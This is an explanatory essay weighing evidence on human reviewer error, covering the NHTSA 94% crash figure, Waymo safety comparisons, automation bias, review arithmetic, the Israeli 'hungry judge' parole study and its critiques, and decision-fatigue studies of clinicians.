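# How strong is the evidence that human reviewers are unreliable enough to remove?

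## What would have to be shown before removing a human reviewer

A human reviewer is a person who judges a case, or checks a machine's judgement, and has the power to change the result. Examples include bail judges, radiologists, recruiters, luggage screeners and programmers who approve an AI agent's commands before they run. Organisations that automate such work often defend the change by pointing out that people tire, disagree with one another, discriminate and miss things. Researchers have spent decades measuring these failings, but it is less obvious what follows from the measurements.

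A full argument for taking the person out has four steps:

1. People make errors in the task.
2. A machine makes fewer errors on the same cases.
3. A person checking the machine adds nothing, or makes the results worse.
4. Nothing else of value goes when the person goes.

Each step needs its own evidence. A study of people working without a machine (human alone) can establish only that they err. Showing that the machine errs less requires scoring it without a person (AI alone) on the same cases. Showing that checking is useless requires comparing AI alone to an arrangement in which a person sees the machine's output and can overrule it (human with AI). *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, divides its evidence along similar lines and stresses that an answer to one question does not settle the others. For example, a score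 may predict reoffending better than judges do and still improve nothing because the judges disregard it.

Accuracy studies provide little evidence about whether removing a human reviewer would lose anything of value besides accuracy. Judges may weigh deterrence and retribution, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, and neither is a prediction that could turn out right or wrong. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that people who make high-stakes decisions have a duty to exercise their own judgement. A low error rate is not a reason to reject that duty, though there may be other reasons to.

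### The 94 per cent claim

Road safety offers an example of evidence of human error being treated as the whole argument for automation. The website of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) used to state that "94% of serious crashes are due to human error" in a section promoting automated vehicles, according to TTNews' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. FleetOwner's *The 94% number* (2016) reported that the agency's head had made the same connection in a January 2016 speech, saying that a human mistake is the critical factor in 94% of fatal crashes and that autonomous vehicles hold great promise.

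The 94 per cent figure comes from a survey in which investigators went to crash scenes between July 2005 and December 2007. NHTSA published it in a 2015 memo and again in *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2018). The investigators examined 5,470 crashes, which the agency weighted to represent about 2.2 million nationwide. They normally assigned each crash one "critical reason", meaning the immediate reason for the event that led to the impact, which was often the last in a chain of failures. They assigned it to a driver in 94 per cent of crashes (give or take 2.2 points), to a vehicle in 2 per cent and to the road or weather in 2 per cent. In the rest, the reason was unknown.

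The same document warns that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash", nor as an assignment of fault. If a driver takes a badly designed bend too fast, investigators can assign the critical reason to the driver, and the headline figure then leaves out the bend. The method also favoured driver-related reasons because investigators focused on the driver's role and did not inspect vehicles in detail, so the vehicle faults they recorded were mostly those visible from outside, such as bad tyres. They left out crashes between midnight and 6 a.m., which probably removed some drunk and sleepy drivers and so biased the results in the other direction. The sample consisted of crashes that brought an ambulance and a tow truck, not fatal crashes specifically.

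In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the separate federal body that investigates transport accidents, called NHTSA's use of the figure misleading and "dangerous". She said it relieved everyone except drivers of responsibility, including those who design roads and vehicles. Streetsblog's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022) reported that NHTSA promised new wording and took the figure down within days. In that interview Homendy also described how automated vehicle companies had used the number: "It's all human error! Our car will just fix it." Earlier NTSB testimony to the Senate had come close to the same argument, linking the "large majority" of 2018 road deaths directly to human error just before it turned to automated vehicles.

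Even if drivers really did cause 94 per cent of crashes, we would still not know how many of those a machine would avoid, or how many new ones it would cause. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, went back to more than 5,000 of the same crash files to estimate the avoidable share. In *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), it assumed that every car on the road was self-driving, with perfect sensors and systems that never failed. Such cars would avoid crashes caused purely by failures of perception (23 per cent) and those involving an incapacitated driver (10 per cent). The other two-thirds might still happen unless designers also made the cars prioritise safety over speed and convenience.

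Direct comparisons have since superseded that estimate. In *Rise of the machines*, another IIHS study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years, and found that the Waymo cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile. The rates were 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* (2026). This is strong evidence that one machine errs less than people do, and it does not depend on the 94 per cent figure. Teoh and colleagues limit the result to the vehicles they studied.

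Even here, the machine and the humans have to be compared on the same cases. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reported that the gap was 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent in San Francisco. Comparing a machine's record in Phoenix with that of human drivers in San Francisco would therefore measure differences between the cities as well as between the drivers. A comparison of driverless cars with human drivers also does not show whether a person supervising the car would make it safer still, which requires evidence about how people behave when they watch a machine.

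### How people go wrong, alone and beside a machine

*Bias* is error that leans in one direction. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is biased, and so is an official who treats one group more harshly than another. *Noise* is unwanted variation between judgements of the same or equivalent cases, as when one teacher gives an essay a B and another gives it a D. The two need different remedies, because averaging several people's judgements reduces noise but not any bias they share.

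*Decision fatigue* is the idea that making many decisions in a row makes later ones worse or lazier. For example, a shopper might compare prices carefully in the first aisle and grab whatever is nearest in the last. The idea is famous largely because of a study of Israeli parole judges. The *vigilance decrement* is the tendency to miss more rare signals the longer a person watches for them. A parent might look at a baby monitor constantly for ten minutes and hardly at all an hour later. This problem comes from the long stretch in which nothing happens, so a lighter caseload might not fix it.

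*Automation bias* means following a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, including when the output is wrong. It produces two kinds of error, which psychologists first described in airline pilots. A *commission error* is acting on a machine's wrong advice, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a writer leaves "form" where "from" should stand because the spellchecker underlined nothing. Jovchevski and colleagues add the condition that the person must have contrary evidence within reach and a reasonable chance to consult it. If an employer allows a few seconds per case, the resulting errors reflect the workload, and the natural response is to change the task.

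*Complacency* is checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. NTSB (2026) investigators concluded that drivers' overreliance on Ford's hands-free driving system contributed to two fatal crashes in 2024, in which the cars failed to stop for stationary vehicles. Researchers have also documented the reverse mistake, *algorithm aversion*, in which people discount a machine's advice after seeing it err, even though it outperforms them.

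### Which findings to trust

A single study can mislead on any of these points. *Replication* means running a study again with new data to see whether the result holds. *Re-analysis* means analysing the original data again with different methods or assumptions, as IIHS did with the crash files. This can change a result considerably. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, used public data on 246 programming tasks and found that AI tools had slowed developers by 19 or 24 per cent, depending on which average is used. *Preregistration* means publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before seeing the data, so that researchers cannot try twenty analyses and report only the one that worked.

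Some gaps in the data remain even with all three practices. For example, a court can learn whether a released defendant reoffends, but not whether a jailed one would have. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, and it complicates any comparison of a judge with an algorithm on past cases.

The best general evidence on people working with AI has passed two of these tests. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in a meta-analysis that *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes as preregistered. People with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same team, found the same pattern in a larger and newer set of experiments, where people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations and fell short of the better of the two by 0.35.

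The second figure compares the combination with whichever did better alone, which in some experiments was the person, so it doesn't show that human reviewers should be removed. That decision depends on how the combination compares with AI alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts that the 2024 results differed according to whether the person or the AI was better. Where people were better, the combination outperformed the better of the two by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding the person reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so an average is a poor guide to any particular job.

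### The arithmetic of review

Simple arithmetic explains most of that split. Suppose a machine gets a share *e* of cases wrong. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong outputs (the *catch rate*) and changes a share *o* of the right outputs to wrong ones (the *false override rate*). The errors left after review are the machine's errors that the reviewer missed plus the right answers that the reviewer spoiled:

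*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

This is smaller than *e* only if *ec* > (1 − *e*)*o*.

The same reviewer can lower or raise the error rate, depending on how often the machine errs (*e*). Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the wrong outputs (*c*) and spoils 2 per cent of the right ones (*o*). If the machine errs in 10 per cent of 1,000 cases, the reviewer fixes 50 of 100 errors and spoils 18 of 900 right answers, so error falls to 6.8 per cent. If the machine errs in only 1 per cent of cases, the reviewer fixes 5 of 10 errors and spoils about 20 of 990 right answers, so error rises to about 2.5 per cent. The reviewer breaks even when *e* = *o*/(*c* + *o*), which here is a machine error rate of about 3.8 per cent.

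Measured rates can be much worse than these. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants worked with an AI adviser that was right 75 per cent of the time. They overrode correct advice in 20.8 per cent of trials and wrong advice in 9.7 per cent. That is a catch rate of 39 per cent and a false override rate of 28 per cent, and it raised error from 25 per cent to about 36. Reviewers with those rates would reduce error only if the machine were wrong more than two times in five. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found something similar in lie detection. People who saw the output of a model that was about 90 per cent accurate were 76 per cent accurate themselves, so they must have overturned at least one in seven of its right answers.

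Telling reviewers to trust the machine more, or less, may not help much, because someone who overrides it more often tends to catch more errors but also change more right answers to wrong ones. The four conditions in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* changed how often people followed the advice without changing how well they told good advice from bad. Collecting the human's and the machine's judgements independently and then combining them might work better, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports higher accuracy from doing so. So a finding that people handle advice badly may be a reason to change their task, but it doesn't show that their judgement is worthless.

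*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), which presents a method for deciding which cases to send to people, takes the opposite shortcut and assumes that reviewers are always right. This is a deliberate simplification, but it sets *c* to 100 per cent and *o* to zero, and with those values review can never do harm.

So far every error has counted the same. If a missed machine error instead costs four times as much as a false override, the reviewer who made things worse at a 1 per cent error rate roughly breaks even, and at ten times the cost, the reviewer is well worth having. Reviewers' time also costs money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule that includes this cost. A person should review a field when the probability that the machine read it correctly is below 1 − *r* − *k*/*L*,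 where *r* is the error rate left after review, *k* the cost of reviewing and *L* the loss from an error. If *r* is 2 per cent and an error costs a hundred times as much as a review, people should check every reading below 97 per cent. For a field where an error costs only ten times as much as a review, the threshold drops to 88 per cent, so the two fields need different thresholds.

A reviewer's catch rate also depends on how hard the errors are to see. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces that commercial algorithms had wrongly matched. At a lenient setting, which lets more false matches through, the volunteers missed 8.5 per cent of them. At a strict setting they missed 21 per cent, because the false matches that remain are between people who really do look alike. Improving the machine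 can therefore leave reviewers with fewer errors to catch and make those errors harder to see. A manager who measured the catch rate on easy errors would overestimate how often reviewers catch hard ones.

The volunteers also accepted only 67 per cent of true matches, a high false override rate that would probably be much lower in ordinary traffic. The researchers had picked the least similar true matches available above the strictest threshold and counted "not sure" as a rejection. They also hid the algorithm's verdict, which removed automation bias, so the catch rate could be lower in a working system.

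A reviewer's assumptions about the machine also matter, even when the reviewer is another AI model. Lijo had one model check financial briefs drafted by another. When the checking model was told that the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it really did, it verified far fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, up from none. Replacing a complacent human reviewer with a second model therefore does not automatically remove the complacency.

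All of these calculations need a value for *e*, the machine's error rate, which an organisation has to measure on its own cases. Lijo gives an example in which finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours. In that example, checking stops being worthwhile once the machine errs in fewer than about 0.85 per cent of drafts. The model leaves out false overrides, and including them would make checking worthwhile less often. To be 95 per cent confident that a machine's error rate is below that threshold, someone has to audit about 350 of its drafts and find no errors.

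## The Israeli parole judges and other claims that judges are swayed by trivial things

The best-known evidence that tired people judge badly comes from two Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges had more than 22 years' experience on average, and their boards handled about 40 per cent of the country's parole requests. Nearly four in five cases were requests for parole. The rest were smaller requests from prisoners or parolees, such as a move to another prison or the removal of a tracking device.

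A judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. Two meal breaks, a late-morning snack and lunch, split the day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of a session. The share then fell to nearly zero, and returned to about 65 per cent after the break. Prisoners with more previous imprisonments succeeded less often, as did the few without a rehabilitation plan, but the severity of the crime made no consistent difference.

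Danziger and colleagues speculated that making decisions drains a judge's mental resources, and that a drained judge falls back on the easy option of leaving the prisoner's situation unchanged. Favourable rulings did seem to take more work, averaging 7.4 minutes compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones, and their written verdicts were nearly twice as long. But the researchers did not measure the judges' mental state, and because every break included a meal, they could not separate the effect of food from that of rest. Almost half of the rulings they counted as refusals were postponements, so the refusal rate overstates how often the judges turned a request down outright.

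Those cautions mostly disappeared as the finding spread. Daniel Kahneman, the Nobel laureate who had edited the paper for its journal, retold the finding in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. By October 2021, it had become known as the "hungry judge" effect and the paper had more than 1,400 citations, according to *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022).

### Whether the later cases were weaker

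The conclusion depends on the order of cases being effectively random. If weaker cases tended to come later, even a rested judge would refuse more of the later ones. Danziger and colleagues argued that nobody could have arranged this. The order depended mainly on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and the lawyers waited in a room where they could not follow the proceedings. The judge chose when to take a break but did not know what the next case was. The prisoners' crimes and criminal records did not get noticeably worse over the course of a session.

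Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard disputed this the same year, after interviewing people who took part in the hearings, including a judge. The interviewees said the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break and usually left prisoners without a lawyer until last. In Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's data, prisoners without a lawyer made up about a third of cases and succeeded 15 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for those with one. The two researchers also suspected that lawyers with several clients presented their strongest cases first.

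Lawyers could therefore account for part of the fall, but probably not all of it. Even if every early prisoner had a lawyer and every late one had none, the success rate would fall from 35 to 15 per cent. That is a drop of 20 points, compared with about 65 in the original graph. Lawyers who put their best cases first would add to the drop by an unknown amount.

In their reply, Danziger and colleagues added legal representation to their statistical model and found that case order and meal breaks still predicted the rulings. Chatziathanasiou objects that they did not report whether the effect had become smaller. Danziger and colleagues also denied that case order depended on the prison, but they had data on this for only five of the 50 days. Their reply is good evidence that legal representation does not fully explain the pattern, but it does not show how much of the pattern it explains.

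### An effect too large for hunger

Other critics focused on the size of the fall. A prisoner with a 65 per cent chance has odds of nearly 2 to 1 in favour, and one with a 5 per cent chance has odds of 19 to 1 against, so the odds differ by a factor of about 35. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, puts the equivalent at 1.96 standard deviations, more than twice what psychologists conventionally call a large effect. By comparison, when 23 laboratories jointly tested for mental depletion in 2,142 people, they found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero.

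In *Impossibly Hungry Judges* (Nautilus, 2017), the psychologist Daniël Lakens compared the fall in favourable rulings to the height difference between Dutch men and women, which is about 13 centimetres and obvious without a study. He argued that if hunger affected judgement that much, hospitals would not schedule surgery before lunch and driving at that hour would be illegal. He concluded that no psychological mechanism could have produced the pattern and that psychologists should stop citing it.

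This is a strong argument against hunger or tiredness as the only cause. It is a weaker reason to discard the data, because a modest fatigue effect could still have contributed to the curve along with other causes. Glöckner also concedes that a day of real hearings might tire people more than a laboratory task.

### A judge who never tires

Glöckner showed that the share of favourable rulings can fall during a session even if the judge makes no mistakes. He simulated 10,000 cases in random order. In line with the original data, 36 per cent of them deserved a favourable ruling, and these took 7.4 minutes on average, against 5.2 for the rest. The simulated judge decides every case correctly and never gets tired. She works in 60-minute sessions, and if she expects a case to run past the end, she leaves it until just after the break.

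If five minutes remain, only 12 per cent of the favourable cases are short enough to fit, compared with 46 per cent of the unfavourable ones. Out of 100 typical cases, that is about 4 of the 36 favourable ones and 29 of the 64 unfavourable ones. So only about 13 per cent of the cases the judge could still hear are favourable, compared with 36 per cent of all cases. With three minutes left, the same assumptions give about 6 per cent. With fifteen minutes left, the share stays close to 36 per cent because nearly every case fits.

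The same rule makes the rate of favourable rulings recover after the break. A case that did not fit before the break was probably long, and long cases are more often favourable, so the next session tends to open with a favourable ruling. In this simulated court, the time of day makes some prisoners wait longer for a ruling but does not change whether they get parole.

The judge needs some idea of how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues wrote that a clerk revealed the details only when the prisoner appeared. Glöckner thinks rough cues could be enough, such as the amount of paperwork or whether a lawyer is present, but he admits this is a fairly strong assumption. He therefore also simulated a judge with no foresight, who stops after the case that takes her past the time limit. With complete data and unrelated cases, her share of favorable rulings stays flat over the session.

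Danziger and colleagues, though, left the last 5 per cent of cases in each session out of the original graph, to avoid plotting positions with very few cases. This trimming removes the case that runs over the limit, which is more likely to be long and so more likely to be favourable. When Glöckner trimmed his simulated data in the same way, and let each ruling slightly resemble the previous one, a fall of about 15 points appeared even without foresight.

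He estimates that time management and trimming together explain a drop of between 15 and 45 points, which leaves at least 20 of the original 65 unexplained. His account is especially weak for the first session of the day, which also began with a high success rate, because judges are unlikely to have carried many cases over from an earlier day. It also doesn't easily explain why success fell with the number of minutes since the break. Either lawyers or fatigue could explain the rest of the drop.

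### Returning to the parole boards

Glöckner could not get the original data because its providers did not allow Danziger and colleagues to share it. Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta later obtained it from one of the original researchers for *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion* (2019). They reproduced the falling curve and then, assuming that cases were heard in random order, tested whether the curve fitted the depletion explanation.

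If granting parole is more tiring than refusing it, a judge who has already granted several requests in a session should be less likely to grant the next. The data contradicted this prediction, and Danziger and colleagues had themselves found that judges who had granted a larger share of requests earlier in the day were more likely to grant the next. When Daljord and colleagues allowed each judge to tire in a different way, they could firmly reject the theory for only some judges, but they still found little support for it overall. They did not rule out a broader kind of fatigue, in which hearing cases is tiring whatever the outcome. Favourable rulings might also cluster because similar cases arrive together, for instance from the same prison, which would fit what Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's interviewees described.

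Two of the original researchers later returned to the same parole system with new co-authors and newly collected cases. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analysed 804 rulings on new parole requests from 82 days between 2005 and 2008. This time they left out postponed cases and kept the last cases of each session. The share of successful requests fell from 60 per cent to around 30, a large effect by most standards but about half of what the first study reported.

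Meier and colleagues also tested the main objections. Prisoners who appeared later were less likely to have a lawyer, and those with a lawyer had an 18-point higher chance of parole. But the fall appeared among prisoners with and without lawyers. Representation was the only one of the twelve characteristics they checked that clearly changed with position. Glöckner's account implies that longer cases should cluster at the start of sessions, but they found no clear difference in length. The effect shrank but did not vanish when they excluded the first three or last three cases of a session. Excluding the last five minutes of each session made little difference.

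This is the best evidence so far that position in the queue mattered on these boards. But it comes from two of the people who made the original claim, and they needed the claim to be true for their main aim, which was to find out whether early release reduces reoffending. They treated a prisoner's position as a kind of lottery for parole. Prisoners who appeared later returned to prison more often, which Meier and colleagues interpret as a sign that longer imprisonment does harm. The same pattern would arise if riskier prisoners tended to appear later. The recorded characteristics give little sign of that, but the researchers had no data on some things judges must consider, such as pending charges. A team with no stake in the first study could settle much of this by assigning positions at random.

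### Nearly 100,000 arraignments

*Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue* (Shroff and Vamvourellis, 2022) is a much larger test. It covers 96,318 arraignments before 41 judges in a big American city from 2010 to 2015. An arraignment is the hearing at which a judge first sees a person after arrest and decides whether to release them until the next court date. The alternative to release was usually bail, which generally meant jail, because only about 7 per cent of defendants with bail set could pay it at the hearing.

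The setting avoids some of the problems in the Israeli data. Courts scheduled lunch and dinner at fixed times, so judges had less freedom to choose a convenient moment to stop. The order of cases was not random, but it mostly followed the order of arrest.

Raw release rates dropped by almost 20 percentage points between 9 and 11 a.m. But the mix of cases also changed over the day, including the proportion of felonies and of defendants with a public lawyer, so the raw drop doesn't by itself show that judges were tiring. After adjusting for such differences, Shroff and Vamvourellis estimated a fall of about 6 points between 10 a.m. and the 1 p.m. lunch break, and a similar fall between 6 p.m. and dinner at 9:15. Release rates stayed flat from each meal break until the end of the shift.

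Meals made no visible difference. Release rates were 0.5 percentage points higher in the half hour after lunch than in the half hour before it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 points lower to 3 points higher. This interval rules out a jump like the one on the Israeli boards. The result for dinner is less certain because some judges seem to have worked through the meal.

Keeping a defendant in jail may not be the easy option at an arraignment in the way that refusing parole is for a parole judge. Shroff and Vamvourellis therefore tested another possible default, agreeing with the prosecutor. In 39,157 cases with a recorded request from the prosecutor, judges were no more likely to agree late in a session than early. Agreeing may not be the easy option either, since the judges released over 40 per cent of the defendants for whom prosecutors wanted bail.

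If the 6-point difference is real, it is not trivial, since several defendants in every hundred go to jail because of it. But it comes from a single court system and might reflect something about the cases that the records do not contain. Depletion is also a poor fit as an explanation, because the decline appears in only half the sessions and a long meal break does not reverse it. Claims about tired doctors and nurses rest on separate evidence, which may be stronger or weaker.

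### Hot days, lost sleep and football

The parole study belongs to a group of claims that trivial things sway judges. Anthony Heyes and Soodeh Saberian reported that judges in American asylum cases are less lenient on hot days. The legal scholar Holger Spamann answered with a paper titled *No, Judges Are Not Influenced by Outdoor Temperature (or Other Weather)*. The association appears in cases from 2000 to 2004 if Chinese applicants are left out, but not in larger samples, and no theory explains why heat should matter only in that subset. Spamann also found no effect of temperature on the sentences federal judges impose. In California parole hearings, warm weather seemed to lower the chance of release in 2012–15, but that result did not hold up in 2016–19.

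Another study used the switch to daylight saving time, when people tend to lose sleep, and reported that sleepy judges punish more harshly. Spamann has challenged that finding too. A third study reported that judges rule more harshly after their college football team loses. Chatziathanasiou considers research of this kind valuable but much less secure than the work on judges' political ideology, which has a developed theory and a long series of studies behind it, especially of the US Supreme Court.

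Meier and colleagues list further studies in which judges were more lenient on a defendant's birthday, or gave longer sentences to defendants who shared the judge's first initial. One reason to be suspicious of such findings is that researchers could have tested many possible influences, courts and periods. Some associations will turn up by chance, and the surprising ones are more likely to be published and repeated. Preregistration would reduce that risk.

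### From hungry judges to algorithms

Chatziathanasiou's main concern is how people use the parole study. Critics of risk-scoring software in criminal courts worry that it treats some groups unfairly, that its workings are secret and that judges will trust it too much. Defenders often reply that judges are already biased, and cite the parole study. For example, the economist Jennifer Doleac argued in 2017 that the debate about biased algorithms overlooks human bias, writing that judges' "decisions are far less favorable just before lunch" and that football results affect them too. Chatziathanasiou found the study used the same way in academic articles, policy papers and opinion pieces.

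He has two objections. The first is that weak evidence leads people to misdescribe the problem that the software is supposed to solve. Decision software brings its own risks, which a government has to weigh against the benefits. If the government believes that prisoners' freedom depends on when the judge eats, almost any alternative will look like an improvement. He writes that if Israel had handed parole decisions to an algorithm because of the 2011 study, it would have created new risks without fixing an existing problem.

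Chatziathanasiou goes too far in concluding that there is no hungry judge effect. Glöckner's simulation, which he relies on, left a substantial part of the fall in favourable rulings unexplained, and Meier and colleagues have since found a smaller version of the effect. But his objection doesn't depend on that conclusion, because even if every number in the original study were right, the study would show only that judges are inconsistent. It could not show whether they were too generous early in a session or too strict late in it, and it did not compare them with an algorithm.

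There would also be simpler ways to reduce this kind of inconsistency than removing the judge. Meier and colleagues suggest compulsory breaks. A board could also hear fewer cases per session, or hear them in random order so that no group of prisoners always comes last. These changes are worth trying on the Israeli boards, where a case's position seems to matter. Extra breaks are less likely to help much in the American court, where release rates barely changed after a long lunch. The evidence on case order doesn't support taking the decision away from judges in either place.

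Chatziathanasiou's second objection is that courts depend on public trust, and describing them as worse than they are can damage it. He reports that far-right politicians in Germany have already used the hungry judge effect to demand a "diet" for judges, meaning less funding, along with harsher sentences for criminals. This objection holds only if the evidence is weak, because if judges really did deny parole to almost everyone before lunch, the public ought to know, even if that lowered trust in the courts.

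## Tired nurses and doctors: the test of decision fatigue

The depletion explanation of the parole rulings came from laboratory psychology. Other researchers have applied it to medicine, where clinicians make similar decisions all day and record most of them. Several found that decisions changed markedly over a shift. The most rigorous test so far, on a Swedish telephone helpline, found little or no change.

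### The theory of limited self-control

The theory behind decision fatigue is *ego depletion*, which Roy Baumeister and colleagues introduced in 1998. It holds that resisting an impulse or overriding a habit uses up some of a limited store of self-control, so people do worse at the next task that needs it. In the usual experiment, one group does a task that requires self-control and another does an easier version. Both then do a second task that also requires self-control.

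Published experiments seemed to support the theory. A meta-analysis by Hagger and Chatzisarantis had found an effect of 0.62 standard deviations, as they recount in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise* (2016). Another team then concluded that small studies had inflated this figure and that the corrected estimate was close to zero. The 23-laboratory test, which Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues reported in *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016), also found almost no effect.

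In *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, a commentary on that test, Dang (2016) objected that the test's first task may not have depleted anyone. Participants had to cross out the letter "e" according to complicated rules. In the original version, people first got used to crossing out every "e" and then had to resist the habit, but the replication left out the habit-forming stage.

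Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) restored the habit stage in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, which tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories. In 20 of these, participants did the crossing-out task and then tried to trace geometric figures, most of which were impossible, while the experimenters timed how long they kept trying. In the other 16, participants wrote a story, some without using the letters A or N, and then estimated things like the number of seeds in a watermelon.

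People rated the demanding versions of the first task 4.5 on a seven-point effort scale, compared with 2.6 for the easier versions. Yet those given the demanding versions did only 0.06 standard deviations worse on the second task, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. The results were about four times as likely if depletion had no effect as if it had an effect of around 0.3 standard deviations, the size Vohs and colleagues had chosen to test.

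A small effect remains possible. When Vohs and colleagues included the 30 per cent of participants whom their preregistered rules had excluded, the estimate rose to 0.08 and became statistically significant. The demanding tasks also made people only slightly more tired, and Englert and Bertrams (2021) argue in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* that the experiment does not settle the question either way. Fifteen minutes of crossing out letters is also a poor substitute for a day of medical decisions. The replications weaken the main theoretical reason to expect decision fatigue, but only studies of people at work can show whether it happens there.

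### Antibiotics, operations and cautious nurses

The best-known medical example concerns respiratory infections such as coughs and colds, for which doctors often prescribe antibiotics that do no good. Jeffrey Linder and colleagues in Boston examined more than 21,000 visits and found that prescribing rose over the morning clinic session and again over the afternoon one, as Medical Xpress reported in *If you want an antibiotic see your doctor later in the day* (2014). Doyle reports in *'Decision fatigue' may lead to unnecessary antibiotics* that about 30 per cent of patients got antibiotics they didn't need at 1 p.m., and close to 35 per cent did at 4 p.m. The usual explanation is that a tired doctor finds it easier to write a prescription than to explain why the patient doesn't need one.

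Even if tiredness caused the whole rise, it would account for only about 5 of those 35 points. The doctors were already overprescribing at 1 p.m., so a hospital that wanted fewer unnecessary antibiotics would need to change more than the timing of breaks.

The change among surgeons was much larger. Linköping University (2019) described a study of eight orthopaedic surgeons at a Swedish clinic, covering 848 appointments over 133 shifts. The surgeons booked operations for 40.2 per cent of the patients they saw early in a shift and 21.7 per cent of those they saw near the end. Not booking an operation is the easier choice, because booking one means extra paperwork and sometimes extra tests. *Tired Surgeons Schedule Fewer Surgeries* argues that a patient's place in the queue should be unrelated to their medical problem. If so, patients seen early and late in a shift can be fairly compared. Nobody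 checked which patients actually needed surgery, so the surgeons' decisions may have been better late in the shift than early.

In a third study, Julia Allan and colleagues looked at nurses on a national medical helpline. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary, *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2023), the odds that a nurse would arrange for a caller to see another health professional that day rose by 5.5 per cent with each call since her last break, which compounds to about 70 per cent over ten calls. The number of calls since the start of the shift made no clear difference, which would make sense only if a short break restores a nurse almost completely.

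### Tired and fresh nurses at the same hour

Two of the researchers behind the surgeon study, Emil Persson and Gustav Tinghög, later took part in a much stricter test. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) studied Sweden's 1177 helpline in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. The helpline's specialist nurses rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone in person, on five levels from "wait" to "immediately". A nurse takes about 21 calls in a typical shift of six to eight hours, and most calls last less than ten minutes.

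The study was a *registered report*, a strict form of preregistration in which a journal reviews the plan and accepts it in principle before the researchers have the data. Andersson and colleagues developed the plan using 203,100 earlier judgements and specified exactly which calls they would include. They got access to the new calls, which dated from the autumns of 2021 and 2022, only after the journal accepted the plan in May 2024.

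Nurses receive calls in a nearly random order, so they can't save the easy callers for the end of a shift. Shifts also overlap on weekday afternoons, so nurses who started hours apart answer the same stream of callers at the same time of day. Between 1 and 5 p.m., nurses on the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while nurses on the afternoon shift had worked for little more than half an hour and taken about four. This comparison used 9,648 calls and 143 nurses.

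A second comparison covered the five calls before and the five calls after a break of 8 to 40 minutes, in busy stretches when the nurse had no more than five minutes between calls.

Andersson and colleagues reasoned that gathering information costs a tired nurse more effort, so she will ask less and rely more on what she already expects. They tested two predictions:

- A tired nurse will more often choose her own most common rating for that type of call, such as chest pain.
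- She will rate calls as more urgent on average, because sending someone to be seen is safe and saves further questions.

| Comparison | Prediction | Estimated effect of fatigue | 95% interval | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tired and fresh nurses, same hours | Usual rating more often | Odds ratio 1.07 | 0.94 to 1.20 | 67 |
| Tired and fresh nurses, same hours | Higher urgency | 0.05 standard deviations | −0.002 to 0.10 | 22 |
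| Before and after a break | Usual rating more often | Odds ratio 0.91 | 0.77 to 1.06 | 26 |
| Before and after a break | Higher urgency | −0.04 standard deviations | −0.10 to 0.02 | 48 |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. In the shift comparison, both estimates were in the predicted direction but tiny. If the tired nurses rated seven calls in every hundred one level too high, the difference would be 0.05 standard deviations. Around breaks, both estimates were in the opposite direction from the prediction.

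A *Bayes factor* measures how much more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another. A Bayes factor of 22 in favor of no effect means the results were 22 times more likely if fatigue made no difference than if it had an effect in the predicted direction.

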